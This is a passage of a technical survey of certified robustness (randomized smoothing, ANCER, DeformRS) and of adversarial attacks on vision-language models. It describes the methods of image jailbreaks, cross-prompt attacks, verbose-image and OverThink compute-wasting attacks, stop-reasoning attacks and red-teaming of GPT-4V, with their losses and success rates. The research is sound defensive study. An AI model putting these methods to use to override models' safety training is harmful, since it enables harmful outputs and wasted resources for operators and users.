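No one can calculate $p_A$ exactly, so the system estimates it by sampling. The group followed Cohen's procedure, which uses 100 noisy copies to pick the label and 100,000 more to find a lower limit for $p_A$ that has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being too high. In the group's tests, this took 1.6 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 109.5 seconds for an ImageNet image.

Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on $p_A$ is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. With σ = 0.25, no image can have a certified radius above about 0.95, however far it is from the boundary. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. It drops abruptly to zero when that size reaches the cap.

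Heavier noise raises the cap but lowers accuracy, more for some classes than for others. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, cite measurements by Jeet Mohapatra and colleagues on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on cats fell from 67% at σ = 0.12 to 22% at σ = 1, where accuracy on ships was still 68%. This is probably because noise shrinks regions of the input space surrounded by other classes, and cat images lie in such regions more often.

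Smoothing an ordinary classifier works poorly, so developers usually train the base classifier on noisy images. In *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, Pal and Sulam (2023) proved that this does not always help in two-class problems, assuming that training finds the best possible classifier. If the separate regions belonging to one class are far apart, noisy training only increases the smoothed classifier's error on clean data. If the regions are close enough to influence each other, it can reduce the error. Their experiments suggest that real image datasets fall into the second case. They also found that using different noise levels for training and certification can give better results than the usual practice of using the same level for both.

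### A noise level for each image

Motasem Alfarra, who also led the work on the anti-adversary layer, proposed with Bibi, Torr and Ghanem to choose σ separately for each image. Alfarra and colleagues treat the radius formula as something to maximise:

$$\sigma_x^* = \arg\max_{\sigma}\; \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(p_A(x;\sigma)\big) - \Phi^{-1}\big(p_B(x;\sigma)\big)\Big)$$

The search starts from the noise level σ used in training and follows the gradient of the radius with respect to σ. Noise with standard deviation σ is standard noise multiplied by σ, so the algorithm can draw the standard noise first and then calculate how scaling it up or down would change the votes. This makes the gradient much less erratic. For one example image, a fixed σ of 0.5 was too high, and the search settled on 0.368. For another, it raised σ from 0.25 to 0.423.

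They added the search to three ways of training the base classifier. The method from Cohen's paper trains on noisy images, SmoothAdv trains on adversarial examples made for the smoothed classifier, and MACER adds a term to the loss that rewards large radii. The table gives certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, using the best setting for each entry.

| Training method and dataset | One σ for all images | σ chosen per image, no retraining | σ chosen per image in training too |
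|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen, CIFAR-10 | 40.1% | 47.8% | 50.4% |
| SmoothAdv, CIFAR-10 | 46.7% | 52.1% | 52.8% |
| MACER, CIFAR-10 | 43.6% | 52.3% | 52.7% |
| Cohen, ImageNet | 49.0% | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| SmoothAdv, ImageNet | 54.6% | 57.4% | 58.8% |

Choosing σ per image improved SmoothAdv, the strongest baseline, by 5.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 on ImageNet without retraining, and by 6.1 and 4.2 points with retraining. The paper's abstract claims gains of 9% and 6% over the strongest baseline, which these figures do not support. The search for σ added little time per image, raising it from 1.6 to 1.8 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 109.5 to 136 seconds on ImageNet.

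But the radius formula is no longer a guarantee by itself, because Cohen's proof compares the votes at two points under the same noise. If the system chooses σ separately for each input, an altered image can get a different noise level, and the proof no longer guarantees that its label stays the same.

Súkeník and his co-authors give a simple example of how this can go wrong. Suppose inputs are points on a plane, and the base classifier assigns the label "1" to points within a distance of 1 from the origin and "0" to all others. At a point 50 units away, nearly all noisy copies get the label "0" whatever the noise level, so the search keeps raising σ and the radius grows past 50. The supposedly safe region then includes the origin, but a search at the origin that starts from σ = 0.25 settles on a small value and returns the label "1".

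Alfarra and his co-authors recognised the problem and added a memory. For every input it has handled, the system stores the label and the certified region. It then compares each new input with the stored ones:

- If the new region overlaps only regions with the same label, the system stores it unchanged.
- If the new input lies inside a stored region with a different label, the system gives it the stored label and shrinks its region to fit inside the old one.
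- If the new input lies outside such a region but the two regions overlap, the input keeps its label and the system shrinks its region until the overlap disappears.

Overlapping regions in memory always have the same label, by construction. Alfarra and colleagues never needed the last two rules in their experiments, because no regions with different labels overlapped. The radii they reported are therefore exactly the ones computed from the formula.

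### What a guarantee based on memory is worth

An ordinary smoothing certificate applies to a fixed function. If a clean photograph has a certified radius of 0.5, an altered copy within that distance gets the same label on any device, even if the system never sees the original. This case matters most in an attack because the attacker normally submits only the altered copy.

The memory gives a much weaker assurance. It protects an image only after the system has processed it. If an altered copy arrives first, no stored region constrains the copy's label. The system then reserves a region around the copy and, if it mislabeled the copy, may later give the original image the same wrong label. An attacker who controls the input order can exploit this.

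Súkeník and colleagues raise this problem of order along with several practical ones. The system has to store everything it has certified, which is hard for something like a driverless car. Two phones running the same classifier would have to share their stored records, or an image certified on one could have an adversarial example on the other.

They also argue that once the guarantee rests on the memory, the radius formula becomes arbitrary. A developer could use a lightly smoothed classifier and give every CIFAR-10 test image a radius of 4 or 5. The 10,000 test images are far enough apart that these regions would probably never clash, so all of them could be stored in the memory. The resulting radii would easily beat those Alfarra and his co-authors obtained by choosing σ per image, where fewer than 1% of images reached a radius of 2.5.

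The data-dependent smoothing paper responds to this last point by arguing that a memory with arbitrary radii would perform badly, because large regions would soon force wrong labels on new inputs and small ones would offer little robustness. That is true for a system that receives many similar images, but not for the benchmark, where the images are so far apart that the problem never arises. The absence of overlaps in the experiments is also weak evidence, because the benchmark images are far apart, whereas an attacker's image is close to the original by design.

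Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on order and the overhead of the memory, and leave a more practical solution to future work. The gains of 5.4 and 2.8 points reflect the larger numbers the formula returns when σ varies, and are not evidence that a system in use would resist more attacks.

### Why the noise can hardly vary

Choosing σ so that neighbouring images use almost the same noise might make the memory unnecessary, because a modified version of Cohen's proof could still work. Súkeník and colleagues derived that proof and found that it allows σ to vary very little when images have many pixels. The table shows how much noise a neighbouring image must use, as a share of the original image's noise, for any certificate between them to be possible.

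| Vote share $p_A$ at the original image | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| 0.99 | 96.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.999 | 95.3% | 99.4% |

Below these thresholds, the certificate fails even for a neighbour at distance zero. At realistic distances, the two noise levels must be even closer.

The reason is that the ℓ2 norm of Gaussian noise is almost constant in many dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.5, the norm is about 27.7, with a standard deviation of 0.35. If σ is 5% lower, the typical norm is 26.3, about four standard deviations below. An adversarial base classifier could therefore infer σ from the noise and give different labels to two identical images.

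This limit applies to any proof that uses only vote shares. Real networks are not worst cases of this kind, and a proof that used more information about the network might give a stronger guarantee. But smoothing scales to large networks because it ignores their internal structure.

Súkeník and his co-authors thought it very unlikely that the search for $\sigma_x^*$ would stay within these limits, because it uses random samples, in most experiments one per step, and nothing in it keeps σ similar for neighbouring images. They made the same criticism of other methods that optimise σ for each test image. Their theorem shows that σ cannot vary freely and still give an ordinary certificate. This is consistent with the group's claim about the memory, since the group had already accepted that the formula needed a memory.

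They also built an alternative that needs no memory. It sets σ according to how far an image is from its 20 nearest training images, and a constant $r$ limits how fast σ can change:

$$|\log \sigma(x_0) - \log \sigma(x_1)| \le r\,\|x_0 - x_1\|_2$$

With $r = 0.01$, moving an image by a distance of 1 can change σ by only about 1%. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this method certified more than constant noise did at σ = 0.12 and 0.25, mainly because it softened the abrupt drop at large radii, but it was generally worse at σ = 0.5. It made no statistically significant difference to clean accuracy, and numerical problems prevented its use on ImageNet. The authors concluded that varying σ has limited potential to improve on constant noise.

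### ANCER's ellipsoids

A certified radius describes a ball around an image, and the ball can't extend past the nearest image with a different label. If the boundary is close in one direction and far away in all the others, the ball leaves out most of the safe region. *ANCER* (2021) therefore allows a different noise level for each pixel value, so the certified region becomes an ellipsoid, a ball stretched by different amounts along different axes. The paper came from Oxford and KAUST and was written by Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, including Torr, Dokania and Bibi.

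They reach it by a shorter route than Cohen's proof. A function is $L$-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance $d$ changes its output by at most $Ld$. After smoothing, the transformed vote share $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is 1-Lipschitz when distance is measured in units of the noise. As the attacker moves the image, A's score can fall by at most 1 per unit and B's can rise by at most 1. The gap between them closes at a rate of 2 at most, so the label is safe for half the gap. With noise level $\sigma_i$ on pixel value $i$, the certificate covers every change δ for which

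$$\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

If all the $\sigma_i$ are equal, this is Cohen's radius again. A similar argument with uniform noise gives certificates for the ℓ1 norm.

To compare ellipsoids with balls, Eiras and colleagues define a proxy radius as the right-hand side of the formula multiplied by the geometric mean of the $\sigma_i$. If an image has two pixels with noise levels 0.2 and 0.8, and the right-hand side is 1, the ellipse extends 0.2 in one direction and 0.8 in the other. Its proxy radius is 0.4, so it has the same area as a disc of radius 0.4, but the largest disc that fits inside it has a radius of 0.2. ANCER searches for the noise levels that give the largest proxy radius while keeping the best ball that data-dependent smoothing found inside the ellipsoid. The published algorithm solves a relaxed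 version of this problem.

On CIFAR-10 classifiers trained by Cohen's method, the average proxy radius was 1.772, compared with 1.117 for data-dependent smoothing and 0.722 for constant noise. Surprisingly, the largest balls inside the ellipsoids were also bigger than the balls certified by earlier methods. Certified accuracy at an ordinary ℓ2 radius of 0.5 rose from 62% with data-dependent smoothing to 77%, and on 500 ImageNet images it rose from 59% to 70%. But for MACER classifiers on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at a radius of 1 fell from 40% to 34%.

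Volume is a poor guide to security in high dimensions. If the proxy radius of a CIFAR-10 region grows by 1%, its volume grows about 19 trillion times, but the added volume may lie in directions an attacker doesn't need. An attacker who knows the classifier will look for the ellipsoid's shortest axis. For ℓ1 certificates on ImageNet, the average proxy radius about doubled, from 0.729 to 1.513, while the average ordinary radius barely changed, from 0.729 to 0.730.

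ANCER also needs the memory, because it chooses thousands of noise levels for every image. Eiras and his co-authors say that the overall classifier is not necessarily sound without it. For a fair comparison, they let the system abstain whenever two certified regions overlapped, although this rarely happened. They recommend the method for offline uses where speed is not critical, and suggest that developers could clear the memory whenever they update the model. Clearing it would also erase every guarantee that depended on the stored images. The increase from 62% to 77% is therefore open to the same objection as the earlier gains.

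### Certificates for rotations and other deformations

All the certificates so far cover changes to pixel values. Tilting a camera by a few degrees changes nearly every pixel by a large amount without changing what the picture shows. *DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) adds noise to the positions of the pixels instead of their brightness. The smoothed classifier returns the most common prediction across many slightly deformed copies of the image, and the usual proof bounds how far the pixels can move before the label might change.

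The most general version of DeformRS lets every pixel move independently. Describing such a deformation of a CIFAR-10 image takes 2,048 numbers, two for each of the 1,024 pixels, and the certificate may cover only deformations too small to see. Familiar deformations take far fewer numbers. A rotation needs only its angle, a shift needs two numbers, and an affine deformation, which can combine rotation, scaling, shifting and shearing, needs six. For these deformations, DeformRS can add noise to just the numbers that describe them.

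For rotations, the system might try random angles up to λ in either direction. The label is then safe for any additional rotation ξ with

$$|\xi| \le \lambda\,(p_A - p_B).$$

If λ is 30 degrees and the two leading labels receive 90% and 10% of the votes, the certificate covers 24 degrees. Because only one number is perturbed, the high dimension of the image does not weaken the certificate.

DeformRS certified 91.8% of CIFAR-10 test images against every rotation of up to 10 degrees either way. An earlier method by Mohapatra and colleagues, which analysed the network directly, certified 21.8%. DeformRS also certified 96.8% of images on MNIST for rotations of up to 30 degrees, and 39% on ImageNet for up to 10 degrees. Alfarra and colleagues used the same noise distribution for all images, so the certificates need no memory. They trained each network on the type of deformation they later certified.

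The guarantee assumes that the attacker can change only the angle in the system's own rotation function, which starts from the original image. A real attacker would send an already rotated image, which the system would rotate again. Each digital rotation blends neighbouring pixels, so two turns of 5 degrees do not give quite the same picture as one turn of 10. Other certification methods try to account for this difference, and DeformRS says that its results are not directly comparable with some of them for that reason. The certificate also does not cover an attacker who both rotates an image and alters its pixels.

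### Ensembles and confidence

Developers often average several classifiers because the combination tends to be more accurate. In *Certifying Ensembles* (2023), Aleksandar Petrov, Francisco Eiras, Torr, Bibi and a co-author asked whether it is also more robust. An ordinary Lipschitz constant sets the same limit in every direction on how fast a classifier's score can change. They replaced it with a set $S$ of permitted gradients, so that the limit for an "S-Lipschitz" score can vary by direction. This let them compare the certificates of an ensemble with those of its members.

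They derive conditions under which an ensemble is more robust than any of its members, and conditions under which it is less robust. Linear classifiers on two pixels show both outcomes. A positive score means "cat", and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the attacker's changes to the pixels.

| First classifier | Second classifier | Their average | Certified radii: first, second, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 + z_1$ | $1 + z_2$ | $1 + 0.5z_1 + 0.5z_2$ | 1, 1, 1.41 |
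| $1 + z_1$ | $0.2 + z_1$ | $0.6 + z_1$ | 1, 0.2, 0.6 |
| $1 + z_1$ | $-0.8 + z_1$ | $0.1 + z_1$ | 1, 0.8, 0.1 |

In the first row, the classifiers are sensitive to different pixels, so an attacker has to change both and needs a larger total change. In the second, they share a weakness, and their average is less robust than the better classifier. In the last row, each classifier is quite robust, but they disagree about the label, so their average is close to the decision boundary and a tiny change can flip it. Adding robust classifiers to an ensemble therefore doesn't reliably make it robust. The classifiers also need to have different weaknesses and agree on the label.

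A certificate for the label also does not cover a classifier's reported confidence. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 of every 100 labels that it assigns with 80% confidence are correct. An attacker might distort the confidence without changing any label, which could mislead a doctor who reviews only the uncertain cases. Cornelius Emde, Torr, Bibi and their co-authors showed that such attacks can do substantial damage, in a paper on certified calibration presented in 2025. They also derived limits on how bad calibration can become under attack. They gave a formula for the limit on the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and correctness. They could only approximate the limit on the expected calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy in groups of similar predictions, by numerical optimisation.

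### Image certification in 2025 and 2026

Better base classifiers have raised certified accuracy without a memory. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues put a diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise from images, in front of an ordinary classifier and smoothed the combination with constant noise. The combined system certified 71% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. In the tests by Eiras and colleagues, choosing one σ per image certified at most 62% and ANCER certified 70%, but both figures depend on the memory and so come with a much weaker guarantee.

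Exact verification has advanced too. A program called α,β-CROWN combines branch and bound with fast approximate bounds computed on graphics processors, and it won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025. It can verify much larger networks than the 2018 methods could, but these are still far smaller than the models behind commercial chatbots.

Smoothing has the same main limits on larger networks. The radius is still capped, and each certificate still takes 100,000 runs of the network, which require more compute as networks grow. Smoothing also relies on a vote among a few fixed labels, whereas a chatbot can word the same answer in countless ways. The group's later attempts to certify language and vision-language models therefore had to change what the certificate guarantees.

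## 2023 to 2024: adversarial images against vision-language models

Because a vision-language model writes free text, an attacker can have several aims. One is to get a wrong answer, as in the attacks on classifiers. Another is to get an answer so long that it ties up the computer running the model. A third is to get a harmful answer, which the developers trained the model to refuse. Success at one aim is little evidence of success at the others, since a model can misidentify an image without breaking a safety rule. Between January and April 2024 the group released papers on all three. Most of the models it attacked date from 2022 and 2023, and far stronger ones have replaced them, so the success rates below don't describe current models.

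### Why an image is easier to optimise than text

Two teams outside the group showed in June 2023 that an optimised image could override safety fine-tuning. In *Are Aligned Neural Networks Adversarially Aligned?*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues first attacked text-only models. The automated text attacks of the time often failed, but this did not show that the models were safe, because brute-force search still found inputs that produced harmful text. The team then attacked vision-language models by using gradients to adjust the image's pixels, and succeeded easily.

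In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues optimised a single image solely to make a model more likely to produce a small collection of hateful sentences. With the image attached, the model also complied with harmful requests on other subjects that it would normally have refused. Both teams had full access to the models they attacked.

The advantage of images comes from the size of the steps an attacker can take. For a small change δ to the pixels, the gradient predicts the new loss:

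$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \nabla_x L(x) \cdot \delta$$

The gradient's prediction is more accurate for smaller steps, and pixel values can be changed in very small steps. Computing the gradient once also gives a useful direction for every pixel.

An attacker can't change a word by a small amount, and a 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁰ possible versions. The model converts each token into a vector, and the attacker can compute a gradient for that vector, but following the gradient usually leads to a point that matches no token. The attacker then has to switch to a real token, which may be so far away that the gradient's prediction no longer holds, and run the model to measure the effect.

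This slows attacks on text but doesn't prevent them. In June 2023 Carlini and his co-authors conjectured that better text attacks would give the same control over text-only models. A month later Andy Zou and colleagues published a much stronger text attack, which uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens and then tests them.

### One image for many questions

An attacker usually can't know what a user will ask a model about an image, and an image optimised for one question often fails on another. *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (Luo, Gu and colleagues, 2024) proposed the Cross-Prompt Attack (CroPA), designed to make one image work for many prompts. All four authors were in the Torr Vision Group.

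CroPA alters an image to make the model give the same short, wrong answer, usually "unknown", whatever the user asks. Luo and colleagues suggest that people could also protect their own photographs this way, so that a stranger's model can't extract an address from them.

The obvious approach is to run PGD with several prompts and lower the total loss. CroPA adds an opponent. While the attack adjusts the image to make the target phrase more likely, it also adjusts the prompts to make the phrase less likely:

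$$\min_{\|\delta_v\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \max_{\delta_t} \; L\big(f(x_v + \delta_v,\; x_t + \delta_t),\; T\big)$$

Here $x_v$ is the image, $x_t$ is the prompt in vector form, $T$ is the target phrase, and the loss $L$ measures how unlikely the model is to produce $T$. At each step the algorithm picks a prompt at random and changes the image slightly to make the target phrase more likely. Occasionally it also changes the prompt's vectors slightly to make the phrase less likely. At the end it keeps the image and discards the changes to the prompts. CroPA resembles adversarial training, except that it fits an image to the hardest prompts it can find instead of fitting a network to the hardest images.

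The attacks targeted OpenFlamingo, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, whose weights anyone could download. The images came from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and the ℓ∞ budget was 16/255, twice the figure common for classifiers. An attack succeeded only if the reply matched the target phrase exactly. The table gives success rates on OpenFlamingo for the target phrase "unknown".

| Attack | General questions | Questions about the specific image | One-word labels | Captions | Average |
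|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, one prompt | 24% | 39% | 21% | 5% | 22% |
| PGD, ten prompts | 67% | 86% | 64% | 31% | 62% |
| CroPA, ten prompts | 92% | 98% | 70% | 34% | 74% |

Adding prompts soon stopped helping ordinary PGD. With 100 prompts, its success rate averaged 60% on OpenFlamingo, while CroPA's reached 77%. The gap was wider on BLIP-2, with PGD at 69% and CroPA at 92%. CroPA also passed 60% on OpenFlamingo after about 500 steps, while PGD with ten prompts needed more than 1,000.

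To find out why, Luo and colleagues plotted the prompt vectors in two dimensions. The adjusted prompts covered a wider area than the originals, even wider than the originals plus a second set of prompts. This is only suggestive, because such plots can distort distances. More informatively, when they converted each adjusted vector back to the nearest token, they always got the original token. CroPA had therefore trained the image against inputs that lie between words, which nobody could type. It lets the prompts vary continuously, the same property that makes images easy to attack.

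CroPA's success rate depended heavily on the target phrase. It averaged 87% for "metaphor", 55% for "not sure" and 45% for "I cannot answer", with no clear link to the phrase's meaning or length. Halving the budget cut success for "unknown" from 74% to 45%, while doubling it added only one percentage point.

Rotating the image at random before passing it to the model gave hardly any protection. It lowered the average from 74% to 70%, even though the attack was not designed to withstand rotation. In the group's 2017 segmentation tests, by contrast, JPEG compression and blurring weakened an attack that was not designed to withstand them.

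Luo and colleagues also tested three alarming target words, including "bomb", and succeeded 84% to 90% of the time. They connect this result to jailbreaks. But a model that wrongly answers "bomb" to a question about a photograph hasn't given dangerous help, so the test doesn't show that the image could make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse.

The attack also rarely worked on models or images other than the ones it was made for. At most 8% of attempts transferred between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, which have similar designs, and almost none transferred between less similar models or from one image to another.

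### A second team repeats the CroPA experiments

Five researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology in Roorkee later repeated the work in *Revisiting CroPA* (Mittal, Pandey and colleagues, 2025). They concluded that they had reproduced its four main claims: that CroPA works for different target phrases, beats PGD at every number of prompts, improves with more steps, and keeps its lead when the user supplies extra example images. The table compares average success rates on OpenFlamingo, again counting only exact matches.

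| Target phrase | PGD, ten prompts: original | PGD, ten prompts: repeat | CroPA: original | CroPA: repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unknown | 62% | 61% | 74% | 77% |
| I am sorry | 69% | 73% | 83% | 80% |
| not sure | 31% | 39% | 55% | 50% |
| very good | 59% | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| too late | 60% | 59% | 70% | 69% |
| metaphor | 75% | 79% | 87% | 87% |

CroPA won for every phrase in both studies, but its average lead over PGD shrank from 14 points to 10 in the repeat, mostly because PGD did better.

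Some results did not replicate as well. For captions with the target "not sure", CroPA succeeded 0.1% of the time, against 17% in the original paper. When the prompt included two example images, its success on captions with the target "unknown" was 3%, against 26% in the original. The average over all tasks improved with more steps, but the results for individual tasks went up and down.

Mittal and colleagues used the group's published code, so their results confirm that the code gives roughly the reported figures, but an error in the code could have affected both studies. The code for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP crashed until they repaired it, and they could not reach the original authors. They also found the attack computationally demanding, as altering 50 images took more than six hours on a graphics card with 48 GB of memory.

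They then tested three changes. The first replaces CroPA's uninformed starting point. An image generator produces a picture of the target phrase, and the attack starts from a perturbation that makes the image encoder represent the photograph similarly to that picture. On BLIP-2, this raised success from 84% to 93% for "bomb", from 82% to 88% for "very good" and from 85% to 93% for "too late". They also report gains for "unknown" and "I am sorry", but their CroPA figures for BLIP-2 on those two phrases match their OpenFlamingo figures to four decimal places. This looks like a copying error, so the size of those two gains is uncertain.

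The second change adds a loss term that steers the encoder's internal values towards those it produces for a picture of the target. With "bomb" as the target on BLIP-2, this raised the success rate from 84% to 97%.

The third is an attempt to find one perturbation that works on any photograph. Blending several photographs during optimisation raised success on new images from 44% to 71%, but any wrong output counted as a success, and the figures are the best that each version reached at any step. Mittal and colleagues also counted any wrong output when they tested transfer between models, so their 51% for CroPA from BLIP-2 to InstructBLIP is not comparable with the original 8%, which required the exact target phrase.

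Attacks meant to produce a wrong answer have continued to work on newer systems. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) used freely available image encoders to alter photographs so that commercial models described a different picture from the one a person would see.

### Images that waste computation

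A language model keeps generating text until it produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. Its energy use and running time grow roughly in proportion to the length of the reply. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024) exploited this in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images* by altering images to make the model's replies longer. The lead author was at Tsinghua University, several others were at Tencent, and Gu and Torr contributed from Oxford.

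They used PGD to lower a weighted sum of three losses. Let $p_i$ be the model's probabilities for the token at position $i$ of a reply with $N$ tokens, $U$ a distribution that makes every token equally likely, and $G$ a matrix whose rows are the model's internal vectors for the tokens it has written. The losses are

$$L_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(\text{end}), \qquad L_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i, U), \qquad L_3 = -\|G\|_*$$

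Lowering $L_1$ makes the end token less likely at every position. This isn't enough by itself, because each token depends on the ones before it, and after a complete caption there is little left to add. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another, so lowering $L_2$ makes the model less certain of each token and more likely to depart from its usual output. The norm in $L_3$ is larger when the rows of $G$ point in many directions, so lowering $L_3$ discourages repetition. The algorithm adjusts the weights as it runs so that no single loss dominates.

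BLIP-2 normally wrote captions of about 9 tokens for MS-COCO photographs. $L_1$ alone increased the average to 119, $L_2$ to 140 and $L_3$ to 104. All three together increased it to 227. The next table gives the results for all four models, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and a limit of 512 tokens.

| Model | Tokens, original image | Tokens, verbose image | Increase in length | Increase in energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
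| BLIP | 10 | 319 | 32 times | 43 times |
| BLIP-2 | 9 | 227 | 26 times | 20 times |
| InstructBLIP | 64 | 140 | 2.2 times | 2.1 times |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45 | 321 | 7.1 times | 6.4 times |

The paper's headline result for these photographs is that the average caption length over all four models rose to 7.87 times the original. This average hides how much the models differ. The models that normally wrote the shortest captions had the largest increases. Random noise had almost no effect on length, so the increases came from the optimisation.

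The long replies were also less accurate, although the attack was not designed to produce any particular wrong answer. The share of mentioned objects that were not in the photograph rose from 11% to 80% for BLIP and from 19% to 47% for MiniGPT-4.

Making an image took 1,000 optimisation steps, which is more computation than a single long reply wastes. The attack therefore wastes more computation than it uses only if the image reaches the victim's system many times. The main experiments also assumed that the attacker had full access to the model, and a company can limit the damage by setting a lower cap on reply length.

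Newer reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, can be made to waste more computation. In *OverThink* (2025), Abhinav Kumar and colleagues hid decoy puzzles in web text that such models would read. The models spent many times more tokens on their working but still gave acceptable answers, so a user might notice only the delay or the higher bill. The attack used ordinary text, with no altered pixels.

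### Reasoning before answering

Developers can ask a model to explain its reasoning before it answers, a practice called chain-of-thought. An attacker might then have to corrupt a whole argument instead of one word. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*, tested whether chain-of-thought protects vision-language models against images designed to cause wrong answers. The first authors were in Munich, and their co-authors Gu and Torr were at Oxford.

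The models answered multiple-choice questions about pictures from A-OKVQA, a dataset that requires common sense, and ScienceQA, which comes from school science courses. Wang and colleagues first ran two attacks adapted from earlier work. One pushes only the model's answer letter away from the correct one, while the other also pushes its reasoning away from what it wrote for the original image.

Both attacks did less damage when the models reasoned first. When the attack that targeted only the answer letter succeeded, it also changed the reasoning in 84% of cases for OpenFlamingo and in all cases for MiniGPT-4. In one example, the attacked model mistook a panda for a monkey in sunglasses and answered accordingly. Wang and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning can help explain why an attack worked. But the altered pixels influence both the reasoning and the answer, so the change in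 reasoning may not have caused the change in the answer.

Their third attack makes the model skip the reasoning. It raises

$$L_{stop} = -\mathrm{CE}(t_{adv}, t_{tar}) + \mathrm{CE}(a_{adv}, a_{clean})$$

where CE is cross-entropy, which is small when two outputs agree. The first term grows as the model's output $t_{adv}$ comes to resemble $t_{tar}$, a template for a bare answer without reasoning. The second grows as the chosen letter $a_{adv}$ moves away from the correct letter $a_{clean}$. The table shows how many questions the models still answered correctly.

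| Model and dataset | Direct answer, attacked | Reasoning first, better of the two adapted attacks | Reasoning first, stop-reasoning attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (7B), A-OKVQA | 0.8% | 16.1% | 2.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 (7B), ScienceQA | 1.2% | 31.5% | 11.2% |
| OpenFlamingo, A-OKVQA | 3.5% | 10.8% | 5.0% |
| OpenFlamingo, ScienceQA | 3.7% | 28.9% | 20.0% |
| LLaVA, A-OKVQA | 0.7% | 21.9% | 12.0% |
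| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 1.1% | 49.3% | 22.4% |

Wang and colleagues used only questions that a model answered correctly when it reasoned, which favours reasoning somewhat. Accuracy before the attack was therefore 100% with reasoning, but between 35% and 92% without it. This selection can't explain the whole difference in robustness, because LLaVA's accuracy on ScienceQA when it answered directly fell from 83% to 1%.

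Reasoning had looked like a defence because the first two attacks were not designed to get around it. Croce and colleagues had found the same weakness in defences for image classifiers. Some protection survived the adaptive attack, most of all for LLaVA on ScienceQA, but a system that gets 22% of easy questions right under attack is still of little use.

LLaVA could not reason in this way until the researchers fine-tuned it, and the other models did so only because of the prompt. More recent models are trained extensively to reason. Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI reported in January 2025 that giving two such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, more computation for reasoning made many attacks less successful, with some important exceptions. They also tried an attack that, like stop-reasoning, makes the model think less. Longer reasoning therefore seems to help more than it did in 2024,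 but an attacker who can shorten it may still undo the benefit.

### Typed and pictured jailbreaks

*Red Teaming GPT-4V* (2024) was the group's broadest test of harmful answers in this period. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Shuo Chen in Munich led the work, with Gu, Torr and Tresp among the co-authors. They collected 1,445 harmful questions covering 11 safety policies and tried existing jailbreaks on 11 models, some of which accepted only text. The models included OpenAI's closed GPT-4 and GPT-4V as well as others with public weights.

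GPT-4 and GPT-4V resisted jailbreaks better than the open models. Among the open models, Llama 2 and Qwen-VL-Chat were the most resistant. The visual jailbreaks transferred to other models less well than the textual ones.

This fits with the success of Carlini's and Qi's teams in 2023, who could use the gradients of the models they attacked. GPT-4V's gradients were not available, so an attacker had to rely on images optimized against other models transferring to it. A typed jailbreak usually works through its meaning, which any capable model can process. The advantage of continuous pixels may therefore disappear for an attacker without access to the weights.

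Later tests by people outside the group suggest the same for jailbreaks written by hand. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2025) had 26 experienced testers write 726 prompts for four newer models. Half the prompts combined text with an image, for example by putting the harmful words inside the picture, and each of these had a text-only counterpart that used the same strategy. Seventeen people rated the replies for harm on a five-point scale without knowing which model had written them. The success rates below match the share of ratings above the lowest level, "not at all harmful", so they include replies that a rater found only mildly harmful.

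| Model | Text and image | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 7% | 14% |
| Pixtral 12B | 61% | 64% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 45% | 32% |
| All four | 31% | 35% |

Images made the attacks stronger only against Qwen VL Plus, contrary to what Ford and colleagues had expected. GPT-4o was far more vulnerable to text alone. The model mattered much more than the format. Pixtral gave harmful replies to images almost nine times as often as Claude did.

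The low rates for GPT-4o and Claude show that using a picture doesn't automatically give a human attacker an advantage. But none of these images had optimised pixels like those of 2023, so both models may still be vulnerable to that kind of image.

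## 2023 to 2026: guarantees and limits for language models

Chatbot operators would like a guarantee against jailbreaks similar to the certificates for image classifiers, but an attacker can type anything into a chatbot. The group studied what a prompt can do to a model whose weights stay fixed, and built a system that limits the probability of any given unwanted answer, whatever the prompt. Other teams adapted randomized smoothing to vision-language models by certifying a judge's verdict on the reply instead of the reply itself.

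### Why an image certificate does not fit text

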